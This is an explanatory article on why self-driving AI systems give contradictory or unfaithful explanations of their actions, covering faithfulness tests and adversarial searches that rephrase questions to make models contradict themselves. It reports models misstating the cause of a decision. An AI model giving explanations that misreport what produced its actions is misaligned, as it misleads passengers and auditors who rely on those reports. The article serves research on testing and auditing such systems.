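# Contradictory explanations from self-driving cars: causes, detection, and consequences for trust and audit

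## How a self-driving car produces an action and a stated reason

A self-driving car is a road vehicle in which software steers, accelerates and brakes, with or without a driver supervising. Some of these systems also produce explanations, which are sentences or short texts stating why the car does or did something. For example, a car that halts at a junction might display or log the sentence "I stopped because the light is red." One computation moves the car and another writes the explanation. The two can run in separate programs or in different parts of the same neural network, and nothing guarantees that their outputs agree. The stated reason can conflict with the scene or with the car's own maneuver. The system can also give contradictory explanations, meaning two explanations of the same situation that cannot both be true.

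### From a camera image to a planned path

Suppose a car is approaching a traffic light at 10 meters per second (36 km/h), 25 meters from the stop line. Its cameras, often combined with radar or lidar (laser ranging), record the street many times a second. Perception software identifies from the images a signal over the junction that governs the car's lane and is showing red. Planning software selects a maneuver, in this case a stop, and computes a path to carry it out. A controller turns the path into brake pressure and steering.

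Many developers build perception, prediction and planning as separate programs connected by hand-designed interfaces. Others train a single neural network to map sensor input directly to motion, an approach that *Alpamayo-R1* (2025), a paper by the chipmaker NVIDIA, describes as increasingly common in industry. With separate programs, an engineer can look up whether perception logged a traffic light as red. A single network may hold no such record, only many unlabeled numbers, so an explanation in plain English seems to offer another way to find out what the car detected.

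The planned path is a trajectory, a series of future positions of the car. NVIDIA's Alpamayo-R1 model plans about six seconds ahead in 64 points, a tenth of a second apart, each with two coordinates and a heading. The network outputs an acceleration and a curvature for each step, and a standard motion formula converts them into positions. Its developers chose this method because they found that raw positions carried sensor noise into training. If the car at the light decelerates at a steady 2 m/s², it slows from 10 to 9.8 meters per second in the first step and moves 0.99 meters (the mean speed, 9.9, times 0.1 seconds). It comes to rest at the stop line after fifty such steps.

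To compare two trajectories, researchers usually compute the average displacement error (ADE), the mean distance between matching points:

$$\text{ADE} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \lVert p_i - q_i \rVert$$

Here $p_i$ and $q_i$ are the positions in the two trajectories at step $i$, and $N$ is the number of steps. The table compares the stop at the line with a plan in which the car keeps its speed. It uses one point per second to keep the sum short.

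| Time | Car stops at the line | Car drives on | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 s | 9 m | 10 m | 1 m |
| 2 s | 16 m | 20 m | 4 m |
| 3 s | 21 m | 30 m | 9 m |
| 4 s | 24 m | 40 m | 16 m |
| 5 s | 25 m | 50 m | 25 m |

The gaps add up to 55 meters, so the ADE is 11 meters. Usually one of the two trajectories is a human driver's recorded path, and the ADE measures the model's error. When both are plans from the same model, the ADE measures how far a change in the input shifted the planned path.

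A trajectory can have a small ADE and still break a traffic law. If the car brakes a little more softly and would stop after 27 meters instead of 25, the same five points give an ADE of about 0.8 meters, but the car has crossed the line on red. Papers also report a more lenient version, minADE, which scores only the best match among several trajectories proposed by the model. *Alpamayo-R1* uses six. If five of the six run the light and one stops, minADE is calculated from the one that stops. The gap between the two scores can be large. For a half-billion-parameter version of the model, the paper reports a minADE of 0.955 meters over six seconds, while in a separate test the single most likely trajectory from a model of that size had an ADE of 2.12 meters.

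### Plausible, grounded and faithful explanations

Suppose a van has already stopped ahead of the car. The light is red, but the planner brakes because of the van and would have braked behind it on green as well. From the back seat, any of these sentences would pass:

- "I stopped because the light just turned yellow" is plausible, which means only that it sounds right to a person. The lamp has in fact been red for some time.
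- "I stopped because the light is red" is grounded: the sensor input supports its claim about the scene. It still gives the wrong cause.
- "I stopped because a van is waiting at the light" is faithful, since the van is what actually produced the decision.

An explanation can also be faithful without being grounded. Suppose low sun on the lens leads the perception software to classify a green light as red, and the car brakes. "I stopped because the light is red" correctly reports why the car stopped, even though the light is green. It is probably the most useful explanation the car could give an engineer looking for the fault. A passenger can judge whether an explanation is plausible just by hearing it. Checking whether it is grounded requires the camera images, and checking whether it is faithful requires further evidence, because neither the images nor the explanation shows what caused the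 decision.

In *Explaining vision-based driving models*, a talk from the car-parts supplier Valeo, Zablocki (2025) similarly defines a faithful explanation as one that accurately reflects the model's processing. His closing table covers driving models that explain themselves in language, including LINGO-1, a 2023 model from the British company Wayve. He rates them high on interpretability (people can understand them) but marks them "no" on faithfulness. On an earlier slide he writes only of potential faithfulness issues, which is closer to what anyone can claim about a model before testing it.

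### A separate explainer that describes the action afterwards

The older way to explain a driving network's actions in words is to leave that network unchanged and add a second one that writes the explanation. *Textual Explanations for Self-Driving Vehicles* (Kim, Rohrbach and colleagues, 2018) did this with a controller that takes dashcam video and predicts two numbers, the car's acceleration and its change of course.

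At a red light, the controller receives the four latest frames, each shrunk to 90 by 160 pixels, so a distant signal covers very few pixels. A convolutional network turns the frames into a grid of 12 by 20 cells with 64 numbers per cell. An attention layer then gives each cell a weight, with the weights summing to one, and the controller works from the weighted sum. A cell with a weight near zero contributes almost nothing, so if the signal makes the controller brake, some of the weight should lie on the signal. The controller outputs a negative acceleration, and only then does the explainer start. The explainer takes the controller's two output numbers together with image features and writes a description and a reason, such as "the car stops" and "because the light is red." Kim and colleagues trained the controller first and froze it before they trained the explainer, so the explainer's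 text cannot change the braking.

They distinguished two kinds of explanation that such a system can give. A rationalization justifies the behavior after the fact. An introspective explanation draws on the system's internal state. In their experiment the distinction came down to the attention weights. The rationalizing explainer had its own attention map over the image, with no tie to the controller's. Under what they called strong alignment, the explainer had to work from the controller's map. Under weak alignment it kept its own map, but during training it paid a penalty for departing from the controller's:

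$$\mathcal{L}_a = \lambda_a \sum_t \sum_i \alpha^c_{t,i}\left(\log \alpha^c_{t,i} - \log \alpha^j_{t,i}\right)$$

In this formula, $\alpha^c_{t,i}$ is the controller's weight on cell $i$ at time $t$, $\alpha^j_{t,i}$ is the explainer's, and $\lambda_a$ scales the penalty. The sum is zero when the maps are identical. If the controller puts half its weight on the cell with the traffic light and the explainer puts a twentieth there, that cell alone adds 0.5 × ln 10, or about 1.15, to the sum. The penalty is therefore largest when the explainer gives little weight to a region that the controller weighted heavily.

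In one clip, tying the explanation to the controller's attention made a visible difference. The controller's attention was on a vehicle ahead, and the aligned explainers wrote that the car ahead was moving slowly, while the rationalizing one wrote that the car was turning right. Across the whole test, the effect was small. Human judges rated explanations for 250 stretches of video, and an explanation counted as correct if at least two of three judges accepted it. Weak alignment scored 66.0%, rationalization 64.0% and strong alignment 62.4%, so weak alignment led rationalization by five clips. Automatic scores for similarity to human-written sentences favored alignment more clearly, but neither those scores nor the judges' ratings measured faithfulness. The judges saw only the video and the sentence, so they could not know what the controller had used.

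Attention alignment also constrains the explanation less than it may seem. Kim and colleagues note that regions inside the attention map may affect the output, while regions outside it cannot. If the controller's attention covers a whole junction, "because the light is red" and "because the car ahead has stopped" fit the map equally well. Narrower attention maps improved the explanations but made the controller less accurate. At the setting with the best explanation scores, its mean error in acceleration was 2.68 m/s², compared with 2.29 m/s² when it was not pushed toward narrow maps.

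Kim and colleagues built the Berkeley DeepDrive eXplanation dataset (BDD-X) to train the explainer. It holds 6,984 videos, about 77 hours of human driving, with more than 26,000 annotated actions. Workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk marketplace, chosen for their knowledge of US driving rules, watched each clip in the role of a driving instructor and described separately what the driver did and why. They had to infer the reasons because nobody asked the drivers. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that these labels are observers' rationalizations, and that nobody can collect true human explanations of what a controller computed. An explainer trained on BDD-X learns to write what an onlooker would write about the car's behavior, so the training tends to favor plausible explanations.

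BDD-X is still in use. In *X-Blocks*, Zadeh, Li and colleagues (2026) sorted its human-written reasons into 32 kinds of driving situation, which the dataset itself does not label. They list two later models, ADAPT and DriveGPT4, that likewise take in video and write descriptions and reasons.

### A driving VLA that writes first and plans second

A driving VLA (vision-language-action model) produces both the text and the planned path. Alpamayo-R1 is the one whose workings are easiest to follow, because *Alpamayo-R1* breaks down the time that each step takes. At the red light the model goes through these steps:

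1. A vision encoder converts the camera images into tokens, the units that a language model processes. An image of 448 by 280 pixels becomes 160 tokens. In the main experiments the input was two seconds of history from two front cameras, one wide-angle and one telephoto. This step takes 3.4 milliseconds.
2. The language model at the core processes these tokens along with the car's own recent motion (16.5 ms).
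3. It writes its reasoning text, some 40 tokens, for example that the car slows to a stop because the light ahead is red (70 ms).
4. A smaller network, the action expert, starts from random noise and refines it in five passes into a sequence of accelerations and curvatures, from which the motion formula yields the trajectory (8.75 ms).

The model takes 99 milliseconds in total on a workstation graphics card, just under the 100 milliseconds that the paper treats as the usual limit for driving. Generating the text takes about 70% of that time, and without it the total would be 29 milliseconds. This extra time affects what carmakers can put in a vehicle.

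Here the text is generated before the trajectory, the reverse of the order in Kim and colleagues' system. The action expert receives the text as input, so the text could in principle steer the car. But the action expert also receives the language model's internal state for the images and the motion history, so a red light in the images can make the car brake whatever the text says. How much the text affects the trajectory has to be measured, and it varies between systems. NVIDIA's researchers write that training on text and trajectory together does not by itself enforce agreement between them, and they name contradictory explanations as a possible result.

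The training text needs the same scrutiny as BDD-X. NVIDIA assembled 700,000 video segments with short causal explanations in a fixed structure, and its labeling rules for traffic lights are strict. When a car stops at a signal, the labeled moment is either half a second before the car begins to slow or the frame in which the light turns yellow or red, whichever is later. The labeler may cite only causes visible in the two seconds before that moment, which keeps later events out of the explanation. Another rule gives the immediate cause priority over the background condition, so if the car is not first in the queue, the label should name the stopped vehicle ahead and not the red light. This rule would give the correct reason in the case of the van.

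Language models such as GPT-5 wrote most of the labels explaining the human drivers' decisions, and roughly a tenth need human checking, according to the paper. To determine which decision to explain, the language models used the following six seconds of video and the car's recorded path. The labels are more disciplined than the explanations in BDD-X, but they too were written by an observer rather than the driver. The driving model therefore learns to produce a good observer's account of human driving, and then a trajectory to go with it.

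NVIDIA put Alpamayo-R1 in a test vehicle on city streets, where, according to the paper, it drove without human intervention. The paper illustrates one junction, where the car slowed for a red light, waited, and turned on green, and its reasoning text matched these actions. The test shows that the design can run in a real car, but one junction isn't enough to estimate how often the text doesn't match the driving.

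### Which cars and models write such text in late 2026

NVIDIA's Alpamayo models, aimed at developers from the start, are the clearest case of released software that generates reasons. In its January announcement, NVIDIA (2026) said they would serve as large teacher models from which carmakers would derive smaller ones, "rather than running directly in-vehicle." The first release, Alpamayo 1, has 10 billion parameters and generates trajectories alongside reasoning text.

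Press reports the same week went further. Kundu (2026), in *Nvidia's Alpamayo AI platform for autonomous cars will debut in the new Mercedes-Benz CLA*, wrote that the sedan would be the first passenger car to feature Alpamayo, as driver assistance at "Level 2++," a label for systems that leave the driver responsible. SlashGear's *Nvidia Claims New AI Tech Brings 'Humanlike Thinking' To Self-Driving Cars* (2026) made the same claim a few lines after describing Alpamayo as a teacher model. Both descriptions can be true if the CLA runs driving software that NVIDIA developed with Alpamayo's help. Neither article describes the CLA writing out its reasons or showing them to the driver.

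In June NVIDIA (2026) introduced Alpamayo 2 Super, a model with 32 billion parameters that takes input from cameras all around the car and has an additional output naming the maneuver (yield, lane change, stop). Other software can compare the trajectory with this name, which is simpler than free text. According to Verdict's *Nvidia rolls out 32bn-parameter Alpamayo 2 Super for robotaxis*, downstream planning software can use the reasoning text as well as the path. The model became available for commercial use in August. NVIDIA says the outputs help developers verify the system's decisions, as 钛媒体 reported in *英伟达发布Alpamayo 2 Super自动驾驶模型，开放商业授权助推Robotaxi规模化部署*.

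On November 10, NVIDIA's *Running AV Reasoning Models Within Onboard Compute and Latency Limits* (2026) presented Alpamayo 2 Edge, a 2-billion-parameter version small enough to run in the car. It goes from camera image to trajectory in 160 to 190 milliseconds on NVIDIA's in-vehicle computer. To save time, it generates reasoning text only when needed, so a car waiting at an uneventful red light may leave no text for that period. NVIDIA again intends the text for engineers and their tools. A companion model, AlpaJudge, grades the reasoning, and developers can use the grades to select training examples or as a reward in further training. Alpamayo 2 Edge is available for download but is still some way from use in a car on sale.

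Customers in China already drive cars that use a VLA. IT之家's *理想汽车 CTO 谢炎台积电 OIP 论坛开讲，解读马赫 M100 从技术到应用全流程* (2026) reports that the carmaker Li Auto switched on version 2.5 of its Mach VLA on November 6 in new models with the company's own M100 chip. The same Chinese technology site published the full list of changes for that update in *理想汽车 OTA 9.2.0 开启推送* and, five days later, the list for many older cars in *理想汽车 OTA 8.7.0 开启推送*. Both updates let the driver give compound spoken commands. If told to move to "the lane beside," the car asks whether the driver means left or right. Both lists also have a heading that translates as "VLA communication," but the entries under it concern maps of parking areas, not stated reasons for the car's actions.

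According to the change lists for the MEGA, Li Auto's large van, the navigation screen can now display a countdown for the next two traffic lights on the route. Neither list includes a new display of why the car stopped at one of them, but an earlier release may have added one, since the lists cover only changes. The lists also don't show whether the VLA writes reasoning text that Li Auto logs for its engineers.

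At NVIDIA's developer conference in March 2026, Li Auto presented a successor architecture, MindVLA-o1, that suggests a different approach. Rambler's *Li Auto представила новую базовую модель автопилота* (2026) reports that it uses a hidden world model to simulate likely scenarios several seconds ahead before the car acts. If the car deliberates through these simulations instead of in sentences, it will need another component to tell a rider why it stopped at the light, and that component would face the same difficulty as Kim and colleagues' explainer in 2018.

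## When two explanations contradict each other, and what that reveals

*KNOW How to Make Up Your Mind!* (Jang, Majumder and colleagues, 2023) illustrates the problem with an invented exchange between a passenger and a self-driving car that has stopped at a junction. The passenger asks, "Why did you stop?", and the system answers that the traffic light is red. When the passenger rephrases the question as "Why did you decide to stop here?", the system answers that the light is green. The paper's experiments used language models that answer written questions, not cars.

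They took the idea from Camburu, Shillingford and colleagues (2019), in *Make Up Your Mind!*, who call two explanations inconsistent if they give contradictory arguments about the cases they explain. To make sure that the two explanations concern the same situation, Camburu and colleagues split each input into two parts:

$$x = (x_c, x_v)$$

The context $x_c$ stays fixed while the variable part $x_v$ changes. For the stopped car, $x_c$ is the scene the sensors recorded and the stop itself, and $x_v$ is the wording of the question. The answers "red" and "green" contradict each other because they cannot both be true of the same context.

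Two explanations can contradict each other even when they answer different questions. In an example from Camburu and colleagues, someone shows a model an image and asks whether it contains an animal, then whether it contains a Husky. The model answers "yes" because there is a dog in the image, then "no" because there is no dog in the image. The answers are compatible, since the dog could be a poodle, but the reasons contradict each other.

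Some statements contradict each other in any context. "Cars must stop at a red light" and "cars need not stop at a red light" are contradictory even if the system produced them on different trips. "The light is red" and "the light is green" are contradictory only if they describe the same signal at the same moment.

### A bad explanation or a bad decision

When two explanations contradict each other, Camburu and colleagues conclude only that at least one explanation misreports how the model decided, or that the model decided badly in at least one of the cases, or both. The pair alone doesn't show whether the car stopped at a green light by mistake or stopped correctly at a red one and then generated a false explanation.

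Two contradictory explanations can both be faithful. In the dog example, the model processes the image again with each question, so it may detect the dog when asked about animals and miss it when asked about Huskies. It has then made two decisions, and each explanation correctly reports its own. The error is in the decision that missed the dog. *Cross-Examiner* (2025), a paper on exposing contradictions through follow-up questions, notes a common assumption that a model reasons similarly about similar prompts, but the dog example is an exception.

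Driving models that answer questions about a scene can contradict themselves. Jain, Markgraf and Stähler (2026), in *Cross-Stage Coherence in Hierarchical Driving VQA*, asked a model what was in each of 796 scenes, what would happen next, and what the car should do. A separate classifier estimated the probability that one answer contradicted another. This estimate averaged 0.461 when the model answered each question without seeing its earlier answers, and 0.264 when those answers stayed in the conversation. These averages are not the share of scenes that contained a contradiction. In one scene, without seeing its earlier answers, the model reported a red light to the front right and then planned to keep going at the same speed.

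Many language models generate text by sampling from possible answers, so they can answer the same question differently on different runs. If "red" has a probability of 0.7 and "green" 0.3, two runs agree with probability 0.7² + 0.3² = 0.58 and contradict each other with probability 0.42. *Probing the Reliability of Driving VLMs* (Chang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses this sum of squares to measure self-agreement. The paper distinguishes random guessing, where all answers are about equally likely, from sensitivity to the prompt, where the probabilities shift although the prompt's meaning stays the same.

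In Chang and colleagues' multiple-choice test on driving scenes, OpenAI's GPT-4o chose the right answer 76.2% of the time in a single round. When it had to be right in every round, with the options reordered each time, the figure was 66.1%. They attribute such drops mainly to sensitivity to the prompt. It makes sense to investigate a contradictory pair by first repeating each question in its original wording. If a single wording produces both "red" and "green", the change of wording may not have caused the contradiction.

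### When the car has already stopped

The stopped car differs from the dog example because it made its decision before anyone asked, and a later question can't change how the planner had classified the light. At most one of the answers "red" and "green" can therefore be faithful to the cause of the stop, and neither is if the planner braked for a van. The system may run the stored images through its network again for each question, and each answer may correctly report what that run detected, but the passenger asked about the original decision to stop.

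Two contradictory explanations might each describe what the car perceived at a different moment of the stop. The car in the running example takes five seconds to stop, and a system that replans ten times a second makes about fifty decisions in that time. Its perception software might classify the light as red for most of those decisions and green for a few. Even then, a planner that works properly would ease off the brake on "green," so the green readings would not explain why the car stopped.

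The table shows the possibilities for a car that faced one signal, stopped, and later gave both answers. "Grounded" here describes the answer's claim about the light.

| True light | Light the planner used | "Because the light is red" | "Because the light is green" | Decision to stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | Red | Grounded and faithful | Neither | Sound |
| Green | Red | Faithful only | Grounded only | Faulty: misread the light |
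| Red | Green | Grounded only | Faithful only | Faulty: misread the light and stopped for green |
| Green | Green | Neither | Grounded and faithful | Faulty: stopped for green |
| Red | None, braked for a van | Grounded only | Neither | Sound |
| Green | None, braked for a van | Neither | Grounded only | Sound |

Every row contains at least one unfaithful answer, so when the car has already acted, the contradictory pair shows that the system misreported the cause of the stop at least once. That is more than the pair shows in the dog example. It does not show whether the stop was also a mistake, because the decision is sound in three rows and faulty in the other three.

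To find the right row, a reviewer needs to know both the true color of the light and the color the planner used. The camera images show the true color, but the color the planner used has to come from a record inside the system, and a single network may not keep one. Without that record, the images can mislead, as in the third row, where they show a car correctly stopped at a red light. A reviewer would probably dismiss "because the light is green" as nonsense, although it is the only faithful answer and the only sign that the planner is broken.

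A system's design can help locate the fault behind contradictory explanations. Camburu and colleagues tested a model that judges whether one sentence follows from another. It first writes an explanation, and a separate network then decides from that explanation alone. Given a sentence about a man snowboarding in midair, the model wrote "Snowboarding is done outside" and accepted the statement that he was outside in the snow. But it rejected the statement that he was outside, after writing "Snowboarding is not done outside". The wrong decision was based on the false explanation, so the fault can't lie in the reporting alone.

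In Kim and colleagues' system, the controller sets the braking before the explainer starts, so a false explanation may accompany a good stop. Camburu's doctoral thesis, *Explaining Deep Neural Networks* (2020), puts the explanation first to make it more likely to be faithful. A driving VLA falls between the two designs because its planner receives both the text and information from the images.

### Contradicting another explanation, the scene or the maneuver

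The answers "red" and "green" contradict each other, and the text alone is enough to detect this. An explanation can also contradict the scene, as when the system outputs "the light is red" but the camera image shows green. Detecting this requires the image but no second explanation. Finally, an explanation can contradict the maneuver, as when the reasoning text describes a stop but the trajectory continues over the line. Detecting this requires the trajectory.

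An explanation can contradict the scene without contradicting the car's maneuver, or the reverse. Suppose a car stops at a single traffic light and gives two explanations, one saying that the light is red and the other that it is green. At least one of them must contradict the scene, but both correctly say that the car stopped. A system that writes "I am stopping because the light is red" at a red light and then drives on has described the scene correctly but contradicted its own maneuver.

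Some bad explanations pass all these comparisons. Camburu and colleagues give the example "The car accelerates because there is a red light." The light may be red and the car may be accelerating, so the images and the trajectory both match the sentence. The explanation is wrong because a red light is a reason to stop. A checker can catch this error only if it includes traffic rules.

Researchers use different terms for these problems. Chang and colleagues reserve "contradiction" for a model that reads the current scene correctly and then describes a future that doesn't fit it. They call the red-and-green kind "response inconsistency." *dVLM-AD* (2025) presents a driving model that generates text by diffusion, refining it in passes instead of writing it word by word. The paper describes the model's explanations as more faithful to visual evidence, or more grounded in the terms used here. It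 also reports better overall consistency on nuScenes than on WOD-E2E, two collections of recorded driving, and attributes this to the simpler traffic in nuScenes. Maneuvers there are often just "go straight" or "keep speed," so a good score may partly reflect easy roads.

### Pairs that only look contradictory

The light may have changed between the questions. In Jang and colleagues' exchange, the questions are about the past ("Why did you stop?"), but the answers are in the present tense. If the light turned green before the passenger rephrased the question, "the light is green" is true, though it doesn't explain the stop. In that case the context has changed, so the two answers don't meet the definition. A log can prevent this confusion if it records both the moment each explanation describes and the time the system wrote it.

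A junction may also have several signals. If the left-turn lane has a red arrow while traffic going straight has a green light, "the light is red" and "the light is green" are both true of the junction, but only the red arrow is a reason for a car waiting to turn left to stop. In the scene where Jain and colleagues' model reported a red light and planned to keep its speed, the answer placed the light "to the front right" but did not specify which lane it governed. Their rule-based check counted a contradiction, but there may not have been one if the signal was for another road.

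The hardest case is a stop with more than one sufficient reason. Suppose the light is red, a pedestrian is crossing, and either would have made the planner stop. Asked twice, the system gives the red light as its reason once and the pedestrian once. Camburu's thesis describes explanations that fit this case, called minimal sufficient subsets. Each is a set of input features that leads the model to the same output on its own, and from which no feature can be removed without changing that output. In this example the subsets are {red light} and {pedestrian}. Camburu treats each subset as a possible explanation in its own right and notes that a complete account would list them all.

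Another common method, the Shapley value, divides the credit between the features. It adds them one at a time, records how much each changes the output, and averages over all possible orders. Let the output be 1 if the car stops and 0 if it drives on. If the red light comes first, it raises the output from 0 to 1 and the pedestrian adds nothing. If the pedestrian comes first, the credits are reversed. Each feature therefore gets

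$$\tfrac{1}{2}(1 + 0) = \tfrac{1}{2}$$

"The red light," "the pedestrian" and "both equally" are all defensible explanations of why the car stopped. They contradict each other only if one includes a stronger claim, for example that the car stopped solely because of the light.

Compatible explanations are not always faithful, however. Suppose the planner checks the signal first and, if the light is red, never checks for the pedestrian. Both methods still count the pedestrian as a reason because they test only which inputs lead to which outputs. By the stricter standard that an explanation must give what produced the decision, only "because the light is red" is faithful.

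### Why consistent explanations can still be false

Suppose a car at a red light brakes because of a van, but the system answers "because the light is red" however the passenger phrases the question. The answers are consistent with each other, supported by the images, and compatible with the maneuver, but they are all unfaithful because they leave out the van that caused the braking.

Parcalabescu and Frank (2023), in *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations*, argue that many tests said to measure the faithfulness of a language model's explanations measure only self-consistency. These tests change the model's input and check whether its answers and explanations still fit together, but they never examine how the model arrived at its answer. The parts of the network that produce the answer and the explanation may not even share parameters. A model that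 passes could still contradict itself on the next question.

Their comparison of existing tests includes a good example of empty consistency. GPT-2, a small, early language model, kept the same answer through most of the changes the tests made, which one test counted as faithful and another as unfaithful. The first test adds a suggested answer to the question and fails the model if it switches to that answer without mentioning the suggestion. GPT-2 passed every time. The second test cuts the model's written reasoning short and fails the model if its answer stays the same, so GPT-2 failed every time.

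Parcalabescu and Frank regard self-consistency as necessary for faithfulness. This holds for several explanations of one decision, such as the stop at the light. But the requirement is too strong for a model that makes a new decision with each question, as the dog example shows.

*Explainability of Large Language Models* (2025) argues that an explanation is faithful if the model also answers correctly under stress-test prompts, and it tries out follow-up questions on a model that summarizes driving videos. Correct answers are some evidence that the model has understood the scene, but they don't show what made a car brake. A system could describe a junction accurately and still leave out the van that made the car brake. *Vision-Language-Action Models for Autonomous Driving* (2025), a survey, states instead that the explanations of driving VLAs do not faithfully reflect the underlying reasoning.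 This is a sensible warning, but it is too strong as a claim about every such model, because any particular explanation might be faithful.

A consistent explanation isn't necessarily grounded in what the model sees. Gangisetty, Singh and Jawahar (2026), in *Do VLMs Really Look at the Road?*, found that six openly available models gave highly consistent answers when the wording changed, but also made confident driving decisions when the image was blank. Jang and colleagues also found that models with more plausible explanations did not always contradict themselves less.

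A system can even become more consistent by leaving something out. When Jain and colleagues inserted the model's earlier answers into each new question, the contradiction in the red-light scene disappeared, and they list the scene as a success. But the model's plan was still to keep going at the same speed. The model no longer mentioned a traffic light when it described the scene. It now described pedestrians at the roadside and predicted that one of them would move into the car's path, and the rule-based check found nothing wrong.

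## Contradictions that appear when the question changes

Reading a system's explanations by hand is a slow way to find contradictions, and it may find none. Camburu and colleagues tried it on the model from the snowboarding example, which judges whether one sentence follows from another. They found no contradictions among its explanations for the first 50 test items. Because those items covered unrelated subjects, they next compared explanations that shared a word. They chose "woman," "snowboarding" and "prisoner" because an automated search had already found contradictory explanations about those subjects. They read 20 of the 1,150 explanations that contained "woman" and all 16 that contained "snowboarding," and found no contradictions. Only one contained "prisoner," so there was nothing to compare it with.

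A passenger in a stopped car may miss a contradiction in the system's explanations. The system may answer "because the light is red" to every question the passenger thinks of, but "because the light is green" to a question nobody has asked yet. An automated search looks for questions that expose such contradictions.

### Working backwards from a contradictory sentence

The search that Camburu and colleagues designed begins with a sentence that the system ought not to produce, and looks for an input that makes the system produce it. It has five steps:

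1. Train a reverse model. The system under test takes a context $x_c$ and a question $x_v$ and produces an explanation $e$. The reverse model takes the context and the explanation and produces a question that could have led to that explanation: $\text{RevExpl}(x_c, e) = x_v$.
2. Take an explanation that the system has already given and list statements that contradict it.
3. Give the reverse model the same context and one of these statements. It returns a new question.
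4. Put the new question to the system, with the context unchanged.
5. Check whether the system's new explanation is on the list from step 2.

For driving, they suggest writing the list by swapping phrases that are opposites in traffic, such as "green light" and "red light," or "the road is empty" and "the road is crowded." Suppose a car has stopped, and the system answers "Why did you stop?" with "because the light is red." The swap yields "because the light is green." The reverse model receives this sentence with the camera images and the record of the stop. It has learned from its training which questions tend to come before which answers, and it might return "What are we waiting for?" The search then puts that question to the system with the same images. If the system answers "because the light is green," the search has found a contradictory pair. If it repeats "because the light is red,"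 the search tries the next statement on the list.

The check in step 5 looks for an exact text match, so it would miss "Because the signal is green", even though that contradicts the first answer just as much. Camburu and colleagues mention that a trained model could recognize contradictions instead, but leave this to later work.

The new question doesn't have to resemble the old one, but it should be one that someone might realistically ask. No step enforces this, but the reverse model trains on realistic questions, so most of the questions it generates are realistic too. In a car, the easiest way to get the answer "the light is green" might be to ask "Why did you stop at a green light?" A developer would probably want to count leading questions like this separately.

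Making a system produce one exact sentence is hard. Camburu and colleagues cite an earlier attack on text summarizers that only had to make certain words appear somewhere in the summary. It succeeded 99% of the time with one required word and 37% of the time with three.

### What the first search found

The model they tested dates from 2018, before today's large language models, and was trained on about 570,000 sentence pairs. It reads a premise, which served as the fixed context, and a hypothesis, which the search varied. To write contradictory statements, Camburu and colleagues deleted "not" wherever it occurred. The human-written explanations in the training data also follow a few patterns, which differ by verdict, so they moved words from one verdict's pattern into another's. For example, "One cannot eat and sleep simultaneously" fits a pattern for sentences that conflict. Putting "eat"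 and "sleep" into a pattern for cases where one sentence follows from the other gives "Eat implies sleep." The grammar is poor, but the reverse model usually produced a sensible hypothesis from such statements. Only 2.6% of the test items fitted neither method.

The search found 1,044 contradictory pairs across 9,824 test items. It often reached the same pair through different hypotheses, an average of 1.93 per pair, so only 540 pairs were distinct. Camburu and colleagues checked a random 100 by hand and judged the hypothesis realistic in 82. Most of the other 18 repeated a word, as in "A kid is riding a helmet with a helmet on training." Applying the 82% to all 540 pairs gives about 443, or 4.51% of the test items, which is the reported success rate.

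This percentage is the search's success rate. An ordinary user would probably encounter contradictions less often, since reading the explanations by hand turned up none, but the search must also have missed some because it relied on exact text matches and a short list of rewriting patterns. Camburu and colleagues concluded that the model did not contradict itself frequently, but found the number alarming for such a simple search. They also tested hypotheses that other researchers had written to confuse models of this kind, and the model performed well. Given a bird above water and asked about a swan, it wrote "Not all birds are a swan," and when the two animals were swapped, it wrote "A swan is a bird."

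### A faster search with general rules

The sentence patterns were specific to one dataset, about ten for each verdict, and somebody had to find them by hand. Jang and colleagues replaced them with three rules that apply to most English sentences:

- **Negation:** remove "not" where it occurs, or add it to simple sentences of the form "A is B" or "A has B." "The light is red" becomes "the light is not red."
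- **Opposites:** replace one adjective or adverb with its antonym from ConceptNet, a public database of everyday facts in the form of word triples.
- **Unrelated nouns:** replace the last noun with one that ConceptNet lists as distinct from it, such as "plant" for "human." The rule applies only when the noun ends the sentence, because the software that labels parts of speech made mistakes in mid-sentence.

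ConceptNet contains some errors, such as listing "man" as an antonym of "person," so Jang and colleagues read through 3,000 detected contradictions and excluded a handful of such entries. They also discarded pairs in which both explanations contain a negation, since "a dog is not a car" and "a dog is not a bike" are both true.

They measured the search in two ways:

$$S_r = \frac{N_c}{|D_{\text{test}}|} \qquad\qquad H_r = \frac{|I_s|}{|I_e|}$$

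The success rate $S_r$ is the share of test items for which the search found at least one contradiction ($N_c$ out of all items in the test set). The hit rate $H_r$ is the share of proposed contradictory statements ($I_e$) that the search got the system to produce ($I_s$). A search that tries enough statements can have a good success rate even if its hit rate is very low.

Jang and colleagues compared the older search with the new one on WT5-base, a language model with 220 million parameters, using the same sentence-pair task. In 10 days, the older search generated 24 million statements, about 2,400 per test item. Of these, 384 led to a contradiction, and the success rate was 2.19%. The new search took 40 minutes and generated 88,000 statements, about nine per item. Of these, 1,494 led to a contradiction, and the success rate was 12.88%. On a second task, commonsense questions with three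 possible answers, the new search cut the time from two and a half days to five minutes and raised the success rate from 0.32% to 0.95%.

WT5-base's measured rate of contradiction rose almost sixfold when the search for contradictions improved, although the model was the same in both runs. A low rate can therefore mean either that the system is consistent or that the search is weak. The older 4.51% and the newer 12.88% should not be read as a trend, because they come from different models and searches, and the older figure counts distinct pairs while the newer one counts test items.

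Jang and colleagues also collected human ratings of 200 explanations from each model. Three raters judged whether each explanation justified the answer, on a four-point scale from "no" (0) to "yes" (1). The table compares these ratings with the success rate of the new search. The last column shows the results for a remedy the team tried afterwards.

| Model | Task | Rating of explanations | Success rate | Success rate with added facts |
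|---|---|---|---|---|
| NILE | Sentence pairs | 0.80 | 3.13% | 2.42% |
| WT5-base | Sentence pairs | 0.76 | 12.88% | 11.45% |
| CAGE | Commonsense questions | 0.43 | 0.42% | 0.11% |
| WT5-base | Commonsense questions | 0.55 | 0.95% | 0.84% |

On the commonsense questions, WT5-base had the better-rated explanations but also the higher rate of contradictions. The search found only 13 contradictions for WT5-base on that task, which is enough to show that a higher rating doesn't guarantee fewer contradictions, but not that better-rated models usually contradict themselves more. On the sentence pairs, the better-rated model had the lower rate. These results show more clearly that ratings can be a poor guide to consistency, because the two models' ratings were only 0.04 apart, yet the lower-rated one contradicted itself four times as often.

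### Adding background facts

Many of the contradictions went against common sense. WT5-base, for example, produced both "A dirt bike is a motorbike" and "A dirt bike is not a motorbike." Jang and colleagues therefore tried supplying the models with relevant facts. For each thing mentioned in the context, their method retrieves every ConceptNet triple that contains it and gives triple $j$ a score:

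$$s_j = w_j \times \frac{N}{N_{r_j}}$$

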